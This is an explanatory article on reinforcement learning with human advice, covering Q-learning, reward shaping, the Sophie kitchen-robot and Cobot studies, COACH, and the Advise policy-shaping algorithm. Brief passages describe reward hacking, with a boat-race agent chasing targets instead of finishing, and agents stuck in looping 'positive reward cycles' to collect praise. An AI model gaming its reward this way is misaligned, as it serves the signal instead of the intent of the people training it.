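# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning: getting information from people who are not machine learning experts

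## Why it is hard to get people's knowledge into a learning agent

In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person gives information to a program while it learns a task by trial and error. The person may judge what the program has just done, recommend its next move, demonstrate the task, briefly take over the controls, or pick the better of two recordings of its behavior. Researchers involve people because trial and error is slow, and a few words from someone who knows the task can greatly reduce the amount needed. The goal can also be hard to express as a number, which is the form the program needs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the variant best known from training large language models as learning from people's feedback instead of an engineered reward function.

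Many of the people worth asking are non-experts, meaning they have no training in machine learning, but they may know the task better than any programmer. The difficulty is getting what they know into the program.

### How an agent learns on its own

The agent is the learning program. At each step it observes a state (where it is and what is around it), takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and it tries to find the policy that collects the most reward over time.

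A robot that carries parcels from a mail room to an office might have two routes. The short route takes two moves, first to the landing at the top of the stairs and then to the office. The long route takes three moves, through the canteen and a back corridor. A programmer has set the reward at 10 for arriving at the office and 0 for every other move.

One standard algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. The number estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action and acts as well as it can afterwards. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest number and now and then tries another at random. After each move it corrects the table, by the rule that Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, give in this form:

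Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The term in brackets is the new estimate of the move's value minus the old estimate in the table.

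Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and every entry in the table starts at zero. On its first trip, the robot happens to take the short route. Moving from the mail room to the landing gives no reward and leads to a state whose entries are all zero, so the table does not change. Moving from the landing to the office changes the entry for that move to 0 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 5. On the second trip, the entry for moving from the mail room to the landing becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25.

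Information about the reward travels back one move per successful trip. On a route of twenty moves, this basic algorithm needs twenty successful trips before it rates the first move above standing still, and the robot has to find the office by chance on the first of those trips. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) note in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that basic methods can need millions of samples to find the best policy.

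After enough trips the estimates settle. The first move of the short route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the first move of the long route is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The robot therefore crosses the landing, which is the best choice under its reward. A porter who has seen a trolley fall down those stairs would object, because the reward leaves out that danger.

### The person's time, and the skill to say it

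*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) names two barriers between non-experts and the agent: the time it takes to give advice and the skill needed to put it in a form the agent can use.

People run out of time quickly because most systems take advice one state at a time, and an agent passes through a great many states. They also get frustrated and bored when a learning program asks them a stream of questions, as Cakmak and Thomaz found in work cited by Bignold and colleagues. Some participants said they had begun to "turn their brain off". Comparisons are quick to make, but Muslimani and Taylor (2024) point out in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that existing methods can require thousands of them. They chose two simple control tasks for their user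 study to spare participants, with budgets of 40 and 48 comparisons, but a trial on one task still took about 1 to 1.5 hours.

The skill barrier is older than modern reinforcement learning. In 1959 John McCarthy proposed an "Advice Taker", a program that could learn by being told. Around 1980 Hayes-Roth and colleagues split the process into steps, which Najar and Chetouani list: the system receives the advice, converts it into an internal representation, makes that representation usable, adds it to what the agent knows and judges its worth. In the first working system of this kind, the adviser did much of the conversion by hand, writing concepts and rules for a card-playing agent in the programming language LISP.

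Later systems kept the adviser at a keyboard, writing something close to code. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, let an observer watch a Q-learning agent and interrupt with suggestions in a simple imperative programming language. The method worked: with good advice the agent earned significantly more reward, and Maclin and Shavlik found that the advice helped at whatever stage of training it came. Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, used a formal language from a simulated football competition. In that language "No one pass to the goalie" becomes

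((bowner our {0}) (dont our {0} (pass {1})))

where 0 stands for any player and 1 for the goalkeeper. When a rule's condition held, the system raised or lowered the value of the action in question by a fixed 2.0, and the agent could unlearn poor advice by adjusting its own estimates in the other direction. One rule told players to hold the ball if no opponent was within eight metres. Teams that had it kept possession longer than teams without it in every comparison.

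These languages worked for people who could write them, but very few people could. Kuhlmann and colleagues were therefore building a translator from English, which learned from 500 hand-translated statements and got about a third of new sentences completely right. Language models now make translation far easier, but a designer must still define what the advice can refer to. *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2017) describes this requirement explicitly. Its advisers wrote in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Before anyone could write "get the key and then go to the door", a designer had to supply a vocabulary of objects and relations, and a function estimating how many moves the agent needs to reach each object. The advice helped on the hardest maps, which were rows of four rooms full of nails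 and holes. Without advice, the agent never reached the last door in 50,000 training steps. It did best when rules to avoid the hazards were combined with rules to fetch keys and go to doors.

### One remark, encoded four ways

Suppose the porter watches the robot roll across the landing and says, "Don't go near the stairs." A designer can give the agent this advice in at least four forms.

In **reward shaping**, the designer adds a term from the person to the reward the environment already gives. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi write this as R′ = R + F, where R is the original reward and F is the addition. Here F would be a penalty for moving onto the landing, and somebody has to choose its size. The short route was worth 9 and the long one 8.1, so a penalty of 0.5 would leave the short route ahead, at 8.5. A penalty above 0.9 makes the robot go through the canteen. If the canteen door is locked,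 the robot still crosses the landing with a penalty of 5, since 9 − 5 is better than nothing, but with a penalty of 20 it stays in the mail room. The porter may have wanted either result, and the designer can't tell which from the remark.

Most systems give the person a "good" button and a "bad" button, and the designer assigns a number to each. Judging what the agent has just done in this way is called evaluative advice. It takes little skill, because the porter can dislike a route without knowing a better one. But people react with a delay. If the porter presses "bad" a second late, the robot may already be at the office, and the delivery is penalised instead. The button also doesn't record why the porter objected. A badly chosen reward can even produce behaviour nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi give the example of an agent in a boat race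 that learned to hit special targets along the track instead of heading for the finish.

**A recommended action.** The porter can wait until the robot is in the mail room and press "canteen". This is informative advice, a recommendation of what to do next, and it can carry more information than a yes-or-no judgement. Bignold and colleagues count a judgement as one bit and a recommendation among n actions as log₂(n) bits, so three bits when there are eight actions. The porter's actual words carry less than either if the robot has four equally likely directions, because ruling out one of them gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 of a bit. To give a full recommendation, the porter must say where to go rather than where not to go, which requires knowing a good route and watching at the right moment.

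How the designer uses a recommendation affects what the agent retains from it. Najar and Chetouani distinguish policy shaping, in which advice changes the policy, from decision biasing, in which it affects only the current choice. If the delivery robot obeys the button but keeps updating its table as before, the table's values will still end up at 9 for the short route and 8.1 for the long one, and the robot will return to the landing once the porter goes home. Advice used this way can speed up learning, but it doesn't change the goal the programmer set.

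An agent can use the same kind of advice in different ways. In their experiment, Bignold and colleagues pair evaluative advice with reward shaping and informative advice with policy shaping, but they note that "evaluative" and "informative" describe how the person instructs, while the two kinds of shaping describe how the agent uses the instruction. Najar and Chetouani list systems with the opposite pairings, including several that use right-or-wrong judgements to change the policy directly and one that turns a recommendation into extra reward for the recommended action.

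**A lasting rule** covers every trip, though the porter states it only once. In the notation of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the remark becomes □¬at(stairs), which means "always, not at the stairs". Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) found in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that rules which the agent keeps and reuses match the benefit of state-by-state advice with far fewer interactions. Of the four forms, this one is closest to the porter's sentence, but it doesn't capture the word "near". In the grid worlds of Toro Icarte and colleagues, "at" is true only when the agent stands on the same square as the object, so "near" would need a new relation and a distance in metres. The porter, who never thought about metres, has to choose that distance or leave it to the designer.

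If the designer makes a rule a hard constraint and the rule is wrong, it can permanently prevent the agent from learning the best policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this by using rules only to guide exploration. They guarantee that in a deterministic world the agent ends with the best policy for its reward, whatever the advice was. This guarantee has a drawback for the porter, because the best policy for its reward goes over the landing.

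**A choice between two recordings.** The designer shows the porter a clip of each route and asks which is better. The porter picks the canteen route, which gives the system a preference label. The system uses many such labels to learn a reward model, a function that predicts how people would score behaviour and serves as the agent's reward. This form of input takes the least skill, but it requires a recording of what the porter wants to prevent, and the label doesn't mention stairs. It could equally reflect a dislike of stairs, a liking for canteens or a liking for longer trips. Only more comparisons can distinguish these explanations, so the porter needs less skill but more time.

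### Right, present and willing

To compare advisers, researchers measure how good the advice is separately from how much of it there is.

accuracy = correct pieces of advice ÷ pieces of advice given

availability = pieces of advice given ÷ opportunities to give advice

An adviser who watches a robot make 1,000 moves and comments on only ten, correctly each time, has an accuracy of 100% (10 ÷ 10) and an availability of 1% (10 ÷ 1,000). A second adviser who comments on 800 moves and is right about 600 has an accuracy of 75% and an availability of 80%. Neither figure alone is enough to judge which adviser is more useful. The second gives sixty times as many correct recommendations but also 200 wrong ones, and an agent that obeys every recommendation will make 200 bad moves. An agent that weighs repeated advice about the same state may lose very little, provided the errors are not concentrated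 in the same states.

Engagement is broader than availability. It covers how often, for how long and how willingly an adviser takes part. Bignold and colleagues measure it by the number of interactions, the time people spend on them and their spread over the agent's run. An adviser who speaks at only 10 of 1,000 moves may have watched the whole run and spoken only at the difficult junctions, or may have answered at each of the first ten moves and then left. Availability is 1% in both cases if researchers count to the end of the run, but 100% in the second case if they stop counting when the adviser leaves. Any published figure for availability therefore depends on when the researchers stopped counting.

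Measuring the accuracy of advice requires a known standard of correctness. Researchers usually use the best policy for the programmed reward, which limits them to tasks where they can work out that policy. By this standard, the porter's advice, "canteen", is an error because the landing route earns more, although the porter knows something about the stairs that the programmer left out of the reward. Low accuracy can mean that the adviser was careless, pressed a key late, or had a different and perhaps better idea of the task.

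### Why researchers replace the person with a program

A simulated adviser is a program that gives advice in place of a person during an experiment. The simplest kind is an oracle, which bases its advice on a known solution or reward function and makes no errors unless the experimenter adds them.

The main attraction of simulated teachers is that they save people's time. Muslimani and Taylor tested an addition to four preference-learning algorithms on nine simulated robot tasks. Running each algorithm on every task with and without the addition, from five random starting points, takes 360 training runs. If a person had to give feedback for an hour per run, which is optimistic for the harder tasks, this would take nine working weeks. Their study with real people had 16 participants and two tasks.

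Simulation also makes experiments repeatable. A program can give every algorithm the same adviser, whereas a person who has trained one agent brings that experience to the next. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), an overview of simulated users for interactive systems, gives this kind of control as a main reason for using them. The experimenter can also set how often the program gives advice and how often that advice is wrong, which isn't possible with a person. At 10% availability and 80% accuracy, for example, the program answers at one opportunity in ten and gets one answer in five wrong.

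As a result, many methods meant for people have never been tested on anyone outside the lab that developed them. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithm on people other than the authors. Of the studies that had, only 41% included non-experts, or at most nine of the 45. Non-experts are evidently hard to recruit, since 12 of the 16 participants in Muslimani and Taylor's own study had a background in AI or machine learning.

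Researchers who stop at simulation assume that a method that works with a simulated adviser will also work with people. Bignold and colleagues note that the effect on the agent may differ if real advisers differ from the simulated one in accuracy or engagement. Tired or confused people make systematic errors, which the random noise typically added to an oracle does not reproduce.

Some evidence suggests that results from simulated teachers carry over to people. On one of their two tasks, Muslimani and Taylor's method performed consistently whether the teacher was a person or a program. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that people, unlike simulated raters, often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned similar reward, but agents trained on the two kinds of rating performed almost equally well.

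In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, free to take over whenever they liked. A common type of simulated adviser steps in when the robot's current action is poor, but the robot's actions were about equally good when people took over and when they let it carry on. People stepped in when progress had stalled for a while, and their corrections were often mediocre. The researchers then ranked six learning algorithms with different simulated advisers and with real people. An adviser that reacted to stalled progress reproduced the human ranking exactly, while the kind that reacts to poor actions matched it less well. The comparison covered only six algorithms, and the researchers had tuned the better adviser on human data. Still, even when a simulation only has to identify the best algorithm, and not predict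 its score, its success seems to depend on whether the simulated adviser steps in when a person would.

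## What untrained people did with a reward signal: the kitchen robot and Cobot

Researchers have to watch people before they can build a simulated adviser that behaves like a person. In the founding studies, from 2000 to 2007, people sent rewards and punishments to a learning agent. The agent treated each one as feedback on what it had just done, but people often meant something else.

### Teaching a simulated robot to bake a cake

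*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes how 18 people trained a simulated robot in a video game. The robot, Sophie, stands in a kitchen between a shelf, a table and an oven. It can turn, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another. To bake a cake, it must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. One correct sequence takes 28 actions. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, bring a reward of −1 and send the robot back to the start.

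Participants could send the robot feedback but not commands. They dragged the mouse up to make a green box, for a positive message, or down to make a red one, for a negative message. The size of the box set a reward between −1 and 1. The robot kept acting in the meantime and learned by standard Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. Participants could also click on an object to show that their message was about it. The algorithm didn't use these clicks, but the experimenters recorded them to find out what people were trying to communicate.

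All but one participant succeeded in teaching the task, although a software error interrupted four sessions. Some participants had experience with machine learning. On a scale from 1 (no experience) to 7 (very experienced), they rated themselves 3.7 on average, and the ratings varied widely.

### Guidance, praise and encouragement in one signal

Many participants used rewards to point at what the robot should do next. They had been explicitly told that the messages were feedback, so a reward attached to an object should have been about the last object the robot used. For eight people, fewer than half of these rewards were. Thomaz and colleagues also looked for rewards given to an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. These objects start there, so the robot has done nothing to earn the reward, which can only mean "pick this up". Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such rewards.

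Suppose the robot has just put the empty bowl back on the shelf, and every value in its table is zero. The participant clicks on the bowl and sends a reward of 1, meaning "take the bowl". The algorithm credits the reward to the last action, so the value of putting the bowl down becomes 0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3. The value of picking it up is still zero. The next time the robot is at the shelf with the bowl in its hands, its highest-rated action is to put it down.

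In 2012, *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* built on this habit by extending TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict a person's feedback, so that it could also use feedback on actions a robot seemed about to take. A robot trained this way can learn to avoid an accident without first having one.

Participants also gave more reward than punishment, with 69.8% of their feedback positive on average. Most already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly, so its improvement alone doesn't explain the imbalance.

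Q-learning adds up rewards over time, so too much praise can make stalling worth more than finishing. Suppose the robot is facing the oven with the tray of batter and only has to put it in. Doing so ends the attempt, and the most a person can give for it is 1. If the robot turns away from the oven and back again, it returns to the same state. A participant who gives 0.3 for each turn makes repeating that loop worth 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.75² × 0.3 and so on, which comes to 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 1.2, more than the robot can get for putting the tray in. A real participant would probably stop praising it before long, but MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) report in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that such "positive reward cycles" often appear when an algorithm treats people's feedback as reward. They cite earlier experiments by Ho (2015) among their evidence.

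Students in a later experiment by Bignold and colleagues also leaned towards praise, with 66% of their judgements positive. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, take this bias as established, warn that it can keep a robot from reaching the best behaviour, and suggest that cute robots may make the bias worse.

Why people praise so much is less certain. Several participants said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback, which suggests that some rewards were encouragement. Encouragement is meant for the whole effort, but the algorithm credits it to one action. If the robot turns to the oven empty-handed and the participant sends 0.5 as encouragement, the value of that pointless turn rises to 0.15. The robot picks from the actions with the highest values, so if the others are still at zero,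 it will make the same turn the next time it is in that state.

Thomaz and colleagues had a second explanation, unrelated to encouragement. A Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to a punishment. It lowers a number in its table and carries on from where it is, so people may conclude that it is ignoring them and stop punishing it. The group built a different remedy for each explanation.

### A channel for each meaning

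The designers let participants use a second mouse button to give guidance. Participants could click an object with it just before the robot acted to signal "attend to this", and the robot then tried to choose an action involving that object. Reward still changed the table as before. In the terms used earlier for the delivery robot, the new button gives informative advice and the old one gives evaluative advice.

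MacQuarrie (2012), summarising the 2008 article in which Thomaz and Breazeal brought their experiments together, reports that the robot needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task with the second button. It also failed less often and spent less time in states unrelated to baking. Part of the gain surely comes from the extra information, since participants can tell the robot more with two buttons than with one. But participants in the first study had already been trying to send that information through the reward, where it did harm.

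In another version, the robot looked at the objects it was considering before it acted, and looked for longer when it was uncertain. People then gave more guidance when the robot was uncertain and less when it wasn't. This simple change helps people with little time because it shows them when to give guidance.

To test the encouragement explanation, the designers let participants reward the robot itself separately from its actions in the kitchen, so that participants could distinguish "that was good" from "you're doing well". MacQuarrie reports that this evened out the positive and negative rewards. This is the best evidence in the series that some of the surplus praise was encouragement.

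*Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, addressed the problem of ignored punishment by adding an undo response. It built on the finding that trainers use praise and punishment differently. They use praise to mean that the last action was good, but they use punishment to mean that the last action was bad and, often, that the robot is now in a bad position and should get out of it. Standard Q-learning uses only the judgment of the last action. If a participant punishes the robot for picking up the eggs, the value of that action falls, but the robot is still holding the eggs and its next moves may take them to the oven. With the undo response, any reward below −0.25 also made the robot reverse its last action where it could, so it would put the eggs back down.

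The group tested this online with 97 non-experts, some of whom trained the ordinary robot and some the robot with the undo response.

| Average per training session | Ordinary robot | With undo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 | 37% |
| Failed attempts before the first cake | 6.40 | 3.87 | 40% |
| Actions before the first cake | 209 | 165 | 21% |
| Actions in the whole session | 256 | 224 | 12% |
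| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42.0 | 13% |

The 12% saving over the whole session could be due to chance (p = 0.095), but the other differences are statistically significant. The clearest benefit is fewer failures, which matters most for a physical robot that can break things. The change made further use of a signal the robot was already receiving, so it needed no new button and no instruction to the participants.

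### Cobot and the users who stopped commenting

An experimenter paid for the short kitchen sessions, but Cobot's users could stop training it whenever they liked. Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world founded in 1990, and it spent most of its time in a busy public chat room. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot* how users trained the agent for five months, from May to October 2000.

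Every few minutes Cobot chose among nine actions. It could stay silent, bring up sports or politics, introduce two users to each other, comment on the mood in the room or start a "roll call", a local word game in which people sign up to a shared sentiment. Any user could type "reward" or "punish", and Cobot also counted gestures such as a hug or a spank as weaker signals. It learned each user's preferences separately and combined those of the people present, so that one enthusiast couldn't dominate its behavior. Some feedback was credited to the wrong action, because Cobot also replied when people spoke to it, and a user who rewarded a witty reply was rewarding whatever Cobot had last done on its own initiative.

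Over the five months, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Of those users, 218 gave 20 or fewer. One, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave 594, almost a fifth of the total. For most users, Cobot ended up choosing almost evenly among its actions because they had given it too little feedback. User M loved roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them 99% of the time for that user.

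Cobot's average reward, the usual measure of success, fell as training went on, though. Isbell and colleagues say this happened because people grew bored with things they had once enjoyed, and because satisfied users stopped commenting. User M and another devoted trainer, User S, both gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot had learned what they liked.

If a person stops giving praise because the agent has learned the right action, an algorithm that counts silence as a reward of zero will make the agent unlearn it. Suppose steady praise has raised the value of a task-ending action to 1 under the kitchen robot's update rule. Once the praise stops, each repetition multiplies that value by 0.7, so it falls to 0.17 after five repetitions.

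Participants in the kitchen study gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall, as it had with Cobot. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. This pattern suits Q-learning poorly, because Q-learning benefits most from early rewards. The kitchen and Cobot results may not conflict, though. Kitchen participants ended training when they thought the robot was ready, so their sessions contained little of the period in which Cobot's users stopped giving feedback.

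### The same step, praised and then punished

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that people may also give less feedback over time because they get tired. To separate the two causes, they looked at whether feedback was positive or negative instead of how much people gave. They recruited people through Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Participants rated every step on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−50) to praise and treats (50).

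The experimenters scripted the dog's behaviour, so it wasn't learning anything. On its first two walks, depending on the group, the dog was "bad" (straight across the green), "alright" (a detour that avoided the green) or "good" (the shortest clean route). On the third walk every dog took the detour, so the first step was identical for all participants and only the dog's history differed.

People whose dog had been bad gave that step an average rating of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. People mildly praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. Individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations above 20, but the bad-dog group differed clearly from each of the others. MacGlashan and colleagues call this feedback policy-dependent because it depends on the agent's current behaviour.

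They model it with a standard quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the agent's current policy. V(s) is the value of following that policy from state s. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than what the agent usually does. Suppose that crossing the green is worth 2, the detour 6 and the best route 10. While the dog always crosses the green, taking the detour has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4, and a trainer who follows the model praises the dog for it. Once the dog always takes the detour, the advantage is 6 − 6 = 0 and the trainer says nothing. After the dog has learned the best route, the detour has an advantage of 6 − 10 = −4 and the trainer scolds the dog for taking it.

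The model fits the experiment only partly. It predicts indifference when a dog repeats an alright performance, but participants who saw this gave the lowest ratings of all. They may have been judging the detour against the goal they were given, or losing patience with a dog that wasn't improving.

The resulting algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses feedback directly as an estimate of the advantage. Praise makes the recent actions more likely, punishment makes them less likely, and silence changes nothing, so a satisfied trainer can stop giving feedback without making the policy worse. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it. To allow for human reaction time, typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the algorithm applies each signal to what the agent was doing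 slightly earlier.

One paper compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them and tended to forget earlier training. In one test, the trainer taught TAMER to stay still near a ball, using many rapid rewards, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it drove off. The one small reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to do so. The trainer in these tests was one of the paper's authors, who knew how the algorithm used feedback and deliberately reduced the praise over time, so the tests don't show how well COACH works for a non-expert.

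*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks. The agent learned tasks in Minecraft from the raw screen image, with 10 to 15 minutes of a person's feedback. The paper relies on the earlier user studies for the claim that people praise good behaviour less as it becomes routine. Its results show that an algorithm built on that claim can learn quickly, which is weaker support for the claim than a second experiment with the dog would be.

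## Right and wrong labels in Pac-Man: a programmed oracle and 26 people

Four years before COACH, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) proposed a way to use praise and criticism without treating them as reward, in *Policy Shaping*. Their algorithm, Advise, takes "right" or "wrong" as evidence about whether the agent's last action was the best one available, and it allows for mistakes by the adviser. They tested it only with a programmed oracle. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had an oracle and 26 volunteers judge the same moves, and agents learned faster from the volunteers than from the oracle.

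### From labels to a policy

When an agent adds up praise as reward, it can score well by repeating a pointless loop, as in the kitchen task. To prevent this, an adviser who punishes Pac-Man for walking into a dead end has to make the punishment outweigh all the praise for getting out. Cederborg and colleagues argue that non-experts can't be expected to do this. Someone who only labels moves can call the move into the dead end wrong and the moves out of it right, without weighing one against the other. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the central theoretical contribution of this line of work as the recognition that human feedback isn't the task's reward.

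Griffith and colleagues use two numbers to describe an adviser. The consistency, C, is the probability that a label is correct, and the likelihood, L, is the probability that the adviser labels any given action. C corresponds to accuracy and L to availability. The Advise algorithm needs only an estimate of C.

For each action in each state, the agent counts the "right" labels and subtracts the "wrong" ones. With Δ for the difference, the probability that the action is a good one is

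C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose an action has r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. The probability of getting those labels is proportional to C^r × (1 − C)^w if the action is good, and to (1 − C)^r × C^w if it is bad. With even prior odds, the probability that the action is good is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two. The common factors cancel and only the difference r − w matters, so ten "right" labels and eight "wrong" ones count the same as two "right" labels alone.

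For an adviser with C = 0.7, two surplus "right" labels give 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. For an adviser with C = 0.55, they give 0.3025 ÷ (0.3025 + 0.2025), or about 0.60. Reaching 0.84 with the weaker adviser takes a surplus of eight or nine. Because that adviser's mistakes cancel most of the correct labels, that surplus takes 80 to 90 labels on the same action, compared with about five from the better adviser. At C = 0.5, the formula always gives 0.5 and the agent ignores the labels. Below 0.5, the agent treats "right" as evidence that the move was wrong.

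The agent also learns from the game's own reward. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single number. The agent draws a value for every action many times over and counts how often each action comes out on top. Those shares form its own policy, π_R. Advise multiplies them by the policy derived from the labels, π_F, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

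π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

Suppose Pac-Man can go left or up. The agent's policy gives left a probability of 0.6 and up 0.4, and the adviser has twice labelled up as right and never commented on left. With C = 0.7, the products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for left and 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.34 for up, so the agent goes up 53% of the time. With C = 0.55, the product for up is 0.24, and the agent goes up 44% of the time. As the agent gains experience, its policy becomes more certain and the same labels affect its choices less.

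In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues added an assumption that gets more out of each label. They supposed that the adviser has one best action in mind for each state, so that praise for one action counts against all the others. The weight of an action a then becomes

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

With four directions, C = 0.7 and two "right" labels for up, the weight of up is 0.49 and the weight of each other direction is 0.09, so up gets 64% of the total. Without the assumption, the other three directions would stay at 0.5 each and up would get 36%. But the assumption also makes the formula wrong wherever two moves are equally good.

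### An oracle in two small games

The Pac-Man game in these experiments had two food pellets and one ghost on a five-by-five grid. In the other game, Frogger, a frog crossed a road with two cars and two water hazards on a four-by-four grid. Winning either game added 500 points, losing subtracted 500 and each step subtracted 1. Eating a pellet in Pac-Man added 10.

Someone had marked the best action in every state by hand beforehand. The oracle compared the agent's moves with this list, and the experimenters changed L and C to control how often it was silent or mistaken. Some states had more than one best action, but the formula assumed only one. The experimenters therefore changed the game to take 10 points from the agent for any best action other than the one on the list, so that the listed action was the only best one in each state.

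Advise was compared with three methods that turn each label into points, for example 100 for "right" and −100 for "wrong". Reward shaping adds the points to the game's reward. Action biasing instead adds them to an action's value, and only while the agent is choosing. Control sharing bases some choices entirely on the labels and leaves the rest to the agent. All three methods give the labels a weight that grows with each label and fades over time.

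The scores below compare the reward collected over 300 games with that of an agent without advice, as a share of the maximum possible. A score of zero means the advice made no difference.

| Adviser | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
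| Infrequent (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Inconsistent (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

(The published table swaps the values of L and C for the infrequent and inconsistent advisers, but the paper's text and graphs both give this pairing.)

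Advise scored highest in six of the eight comparisons. More usefully, it never did much harm. With the inconsistent adviser, it performed like an agent without advice, while in Pac-Man the other three methods did worse than that, and control sharing did far worse. Reward shaping also made agents move in pointless loops. When labels were rare or unreliable, Pac-Man moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost came close. In Frogger, where nothing chases the frog, the experimenters had to cut the reward for a label to 1 point to stop the agent from circling forever.

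The comparison gave Advise one advantage, because the experimenters supplied it with the true value of C each time but tuned the other methods only for the ideal adviser. Griffith and colleagues tested how much this mattered by varying the number of points per label in action biasing. In Pac-Man, 1,000 points worked well with the moderate adviser and very badly with the inconsistent one, for whom the best number was zero. A designer who uses action biasing therefore also needs to know the adviser's accuracy, and has to find the matching number of points by trial and error. The settings also depend on the size of the game. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, the three older methods, with their settings unchanged, made almost no difference to learning speed, while Advise still sped up learning.

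Advise benefited in both games from an adviser who labelled one move in ten, always correctly, but didn't benefit from one who labelled every move with 55% accuracy. A right-or-wrong judgement carries a full bit of information only if it is certain to be correct. At 55% accuracy it carries about 0.007 bits, so the infrequent adviser, who averaged 0.1 bits per move, supplied about 14 times as much information. In the simulations in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), more consistent advice also raised the agent's reward a lot, while more frequent advice hardly raised it and extra advice of poor quality slightly lowered it.

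Outside a simulation, nobody knows C in advance. Griffith and colleagues tested wrong estimates of C with an adviser whose true consistency was 0.8. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent wasted most of the advice. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games. However, an agent that assumes C = 1 takes a single mistaken label as proof, and Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can leave the agent with a worse policy, especially when labels are rare.

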